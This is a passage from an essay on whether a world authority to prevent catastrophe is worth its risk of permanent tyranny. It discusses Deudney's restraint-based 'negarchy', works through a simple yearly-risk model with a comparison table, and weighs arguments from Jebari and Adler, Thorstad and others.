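A better answer, from Deudney's *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* (2024), is that a world government does not have to be a world state. He explains that among people who want a revolution in world order because of nuclear weapons, some want a world state and others fear that it would turn into a despotism nobody could check. Deudney himself would have states bind one another through increasingly strict arms control, so that they have fewer weapons and take longer to launch them. States would survive as rivals, so Caplan's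 mechanism for a permanent tyranny would not operate.

Deudney's historical example in *The Philadelphian system* is the American Union from 1787 to 1861. He calls its structure "negarchy", an order between anarchy and hierarchy in which the members restrain one another. The Union's survival over that period is encouraging, but it ended in civil war. Craig, in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, contrasts Deudney's approach with the view that only an authoritative world state can prevent nuclear war.

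Deudney is not optimistic that governments will accept his plan. He used to think that the use of a nuclear weapon would shock them into reform, but said in the 2016 interview that it might start another arms race instead. His restraints also apply mainly to arsenals that states own, so someone would still have to find an individual building a weapon in a rented room.

### Weighing catastrophe against tyranny

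A simple model helps show how much danger from the authority itself would be worth accepting. Suppose that without the authority, the world has a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe each year. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a century is then 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18 percent. Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, cite a similar estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of human extinction or irreversible collapse this century at one in six, which corresponds to about 0.18 percent a year.

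Now suppose that an authority reduces the yearly risk of catastrophe to 0.05 percent but adds a 0.1 percent yearly risk of permanent tyranny. The chance of avoiding both for a century is (0.9995 × 0.999)^100, or about 86 percent. The total risk is therefore about 14 percent, and the authority is worth having.

| Arrangement | Yearly risk of catastrophe | Yearly risk of tyranny | Risk of either within a century |
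| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No authority | 0.2% | 0 | 18% |
| Strong authority | 0.05% | 0.1% | 14% |
| Strong authority at the break-even point | 0.05% | 0.15% | 18% |
| Weak authority that leaves refuges | 0.15% | 0.01% | 15% |

The authority breaks even at a yearly tyranny risk of about 0.15 percent, which equals the catastrophe risk it removes. Above that, the world would be safer without it. In this example, the weak authority prevents only a quarter of the catastrophes but does almost as well as the strong one, because it is much less likely to become a tyranny.

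These results assume that tyranny and catastrophe are equally bad. If tyranny were twice as bad, the break-even point would fall to about 0.07 percent a year and the strong authority would no longer be worthwhile. If it were half as bad, the break-even point would rise to about 0.34 percent. People have good reasons to disagree about which is worse. Extinction is final, while a tyranny that looks permanent might fall after 300 years, but that tyranny might also make billions of people miserable before it falls.

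Estimates of the tyranny risk differ far more than that. Caplan's 5 percent in a thousand years is about 0.005 percent a year, which is too low for this purpose because it includes the large chance that no world government will ever exist. The Cato Institute uses an illustrative 1 percent yearly risk that a democratic world government becomes a dictatorship. It puts the risk over a century at 37 percent, but that is the chance of avoiding dictatorship, and the actual risk is 63 percent. However, the example concerns a full government, and some dictatorships end. Caplan's figure is far below the break-even point and the Cato Institute's is far above it, so the model can't settle the question without a better estimate for an authority with limited powers.

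The benefit is uncertain too. Jebari and Adler expect a world system of governance to reduce the risk of extinction by making war and arms races less likely and cooperation easier. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that a world government would have perhaps 20 times as much reason as the American government to care about humanity's survival, because it would represent everyone instead of about 4 percent of people. He argues that this would not be enough if the risk is very high. Jebari and Adler reply that the main gain would come from ending the rivalry between states. That is plausible for nuclear war but is a weaker explanation of how the system would stop a small group with a pathogen. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that a surveillance state would itself make catastrophe more likely, in which case there might be no benefit.

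The model also treats both risks as constant, although weapons, defences and institutions all change. It assumes no risk of worldwide tyranny without the authority, which understates the risk under the present system, since one state might conquer the others with a new technology.

Finally, it leaves out the danger of setting up the authority. Rousseau thought that only a revolution could unite Europe's monarchies in a federation, and that it might immediately do more harm than the federation would prevent for ages. Craig (2008) recalls in *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* that Bertrand Russell once argued for war against the Soviet Union as the only way to get a global government. If creating the strong authority carried a one-time 5 percent risk of a catastrophic war, that risk would cancel the whole gain over the following century.
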